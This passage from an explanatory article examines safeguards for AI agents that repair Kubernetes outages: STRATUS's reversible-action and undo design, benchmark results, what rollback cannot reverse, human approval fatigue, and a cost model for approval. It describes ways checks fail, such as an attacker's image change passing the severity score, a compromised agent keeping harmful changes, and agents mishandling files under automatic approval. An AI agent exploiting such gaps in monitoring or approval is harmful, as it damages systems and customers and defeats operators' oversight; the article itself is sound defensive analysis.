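severity = w₁ × alerts + w₂ × broken service-level agreements + w₃ × unhealthy nodes

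Each attempt then goes as follows:

1. STRATUS records the current state and severity.
2. The repair agent runs up to 20 commands. Before each change, STRATUS saves the affected object's state on a stack.
3. If severity is no higher than before, the changes stay.
4. If it is higher, a separate undo agent works back through the stack, restoring the most recent change first.
5. If the fault remains, the repair agent tries another plan, up to nine more times.

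STRATUS rejects actions that it can't undo or replaces them with reversible ones. For example, it moves a file to a backup volume instead of deleting it. Only one agent may make changes at a time.

Chen and colleagues tested the effect of undo on 13 repair problems from the benchmark AIOpsLab, using GPT-4o:

| Version | Problems repaired | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Retry with undo | 9 of 13 | 812 seconds |
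| Retry without undo | 3 of 13 | 1,222 seconds |
| No retry | 2 of 13 | 73 seconds |

Retrying barely helped unless the agent started again from the original state. The sample is small and the model old, but a gain of six problems out of 13 is hard to dismiss. STRATUS also repaired nine of 18 problems in another benchmark, ITBench. That result is weaker evidence because restarting pods was enough to clear the fault in eight of the problems.

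STRATUS with Sonnet 4.6 had the highest repair rate in SREGym, 78.5%. SREGym and STRATUS share several authors. With unrelated disturbances, STRATUS's rate fell to 61.1%, while Claude Code, which lacks STRATUS's undo mechanism, stayed at about 76%.

STRATUS guarantees that severity is never higher after an attempt than when the agent first detected the failure, but severity can rise during the attempt. In the paper's example of a faulty image, it rises from 15 to 30 before the undo brings it back to 15, and customers would experience that outage.

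The severity score also can't detect most attacks. If an attacker replaces the `checkout` image with one that steals card numbers but still processes orders, no alert fires and STRATUS keeps the change. The repair agent decides whether to keep its own changes, so a compromised agent could keep a change that caused an outage. A separate program should make that decision.

### What rollback cannot reverse

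STRATUS can restore Kubernetes objects because the API server holds a complete description of them. Many effects of an agent's actions are outside the API server:

- Once someone has read a password, the team can replace it but can't take back whatever the attacker has already copied with it.
- An email or a payment to an outside company can't be unsent. A refund is a second transaction.
- Deleted data is gone if nobody has a backup.
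- An undo can bring a service back, but customers have already lost the minutes it was down.

*Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* adds that removing a failed attempt from the agent's transcript doesn't undo what the attempt did. Cached data from the attempt can also remain in the model server. In 25 of 63 audited cases, this data changed a later protected decision, even though the attempt's text was no longer in the request. Rebuilding the cache fixed every case.

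Restoring an old state can cause harm. *Always-On Agents* (2026) describes attacks in which a restore repeats an action that has already taken effect or revives a permission that should have expired. In a cluster, an agent that restores an old RoleBinding could give back access that an engineer had just revoked. According to the survey, researchers often build rollback mechanisms but almost never measure how well systems recover.

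STRATUS's rule that only one agent writes at a time does not hold in a shared cluster, where engineers, autoscalers and release pipelines all change the same objects. If the agent restores a Deployment to its state from ten minutes earlier, it may erase a fix an engineer has made since then. *Tracking State Footprints* (2026) proposes attaching an identifier to each task and passing it to every system the task touches, so that an orchestrator can reverse one task without disturbing another. This is still a research proposal, and each system would have to support it.

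### Approval delay and fatigue

An approver can stop an irreversible action only if they notice it. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* uses "approval fatigue" to mean that people stop paying close attention to what they approve. To measure it, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers do coding work in which one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

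Anthropic published these figures to justify making the classifier the default. The testers were also not working on their own systems, so an on-call engineer responsible for `checkout` may well be more careful than they were. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure. It also found that Claude Code users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of individual permission requests, so one approval for a whole repair may get more attention than ten approvals for its separate commands.

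People who review agents' code also become more lenient. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 reviewers of pull requests written by coding agents. Their approval rate rose from 27.9% in the earliest tenth of their reviews to 42.4% in the latest, while they wrote 22% fewer comments on the code. Better code could explain some of this. The median wait for a review grew from 3.9 hours to 13.5, which would be far too slow for an agent that repairs outages through ordinary pull requests.

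Other people stop reviewing altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that automatic approval was a factor in 80. Practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described skipping reviews under time pressure, which on-call engineers also face during outages.

All of this evidence comes from software development or general use of agents. SREGym and InfraBench have no human approver, and the STRATUS comparison varies only retry and undo. None of them varies an operations agent's write access, the wait for approval, or whether the approver has already answered 50 requests, so the effect of these restrictions on repairs in a live cluster is unmeasured.

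### When approval pays for itself

A simple calculation can still show which of these unknowns matter most. The following numbers are purely illustrative:

- A team has 40 incidents a month, and its agent can repair 30 of them.
- An automatic repair ends an incident 30 minutes sooner than an engineer would.
- Waiting for approval takes 10 of those minutes.
- One harmful action costs as much as 3,000 minutes of an ordinary incident.

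Ignoring losses from harmful repairs, automatic repair saves 900 minutes a month and repair with approval saves 600, a difference of 300. If *p* is the chance that a proposed repair is harmful and *c* is the share of harmful repairs that the approver catches, approval prevents an average loss of 30 × *p* × *c* × 3,000 minutes a month. Approval saves time overall when that exceeds 300, which means *p* is greater than 1/(300*c*).

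With a perfect approver, the break-even point is one harmful repair in 300, or about one every ten months. The break-even point is higher with a less careful approver, and the team should then also consider a read-only agent, which saves none of these minutes but can't make a harmful change. The table shows the best option at each value of *p*.

| Harmful repairs the approver catches | Automatic repair is best | Approval is best | Read-only is best |
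|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | Below 0.33% | Above 0.33% | Never |
| 90% | Below 0.37% | 0.37% to 6.7% | Above 6.7% |
| 50% | Below 0.67% | 0.67% to 1.3% | Above 1.3% |
| 13.6%, as in Anthropic's test | Below 1% | Never | Above 1% |

In the last row, approval is never the best choice. When *p* is low, the delay outweighs the harm the approver prevents, and when *p* is high, so much harm gets past the approver that a read-only agent would be better. With these numbers, approval is worth having only if the approver catches more than a third of harmful repairs, which is the 10 minutes lost divided by the 30 saved.

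The real value of *p* is uncertain. The five flagged commands in InfraBench's 515 trials suggest a value near 1%, though few such mistakes would result in 3,000 lost minutes. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* cites a production agent with 7.1% "agent-induced errors", most of which were presumably minor.

The calculation works better for mistakes than for attacks, because an attacker can make the agent propose harmful repairs as often as the system allows and will choose the most damaging action available. Past error rates are therefore of little use for estimating *p*. The team has more control over how much damage the worst action can do. Suppose the `restart-only` policy limits the agent to restarting `checkout`, and an unnecessary restart wastes 15 minutes. Even a perfect approver would then be worth the wait only if more than two-thirds of the proposed restarts were harmful. The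 agent can reasonably act without approval if there is a limit on how often it can restart the service.

That freedom covers only faults that a restart can fix. In SREGym, `kubectl rollout`, which the agents used to restart Deployments, made up 29% to 40% of the changes by Claude Code and Codex. Many of the other changes were configuration edits, where a mistake or an attack can do far more harm than losing 15 minutes, so approval is more likely to be worth the delay.
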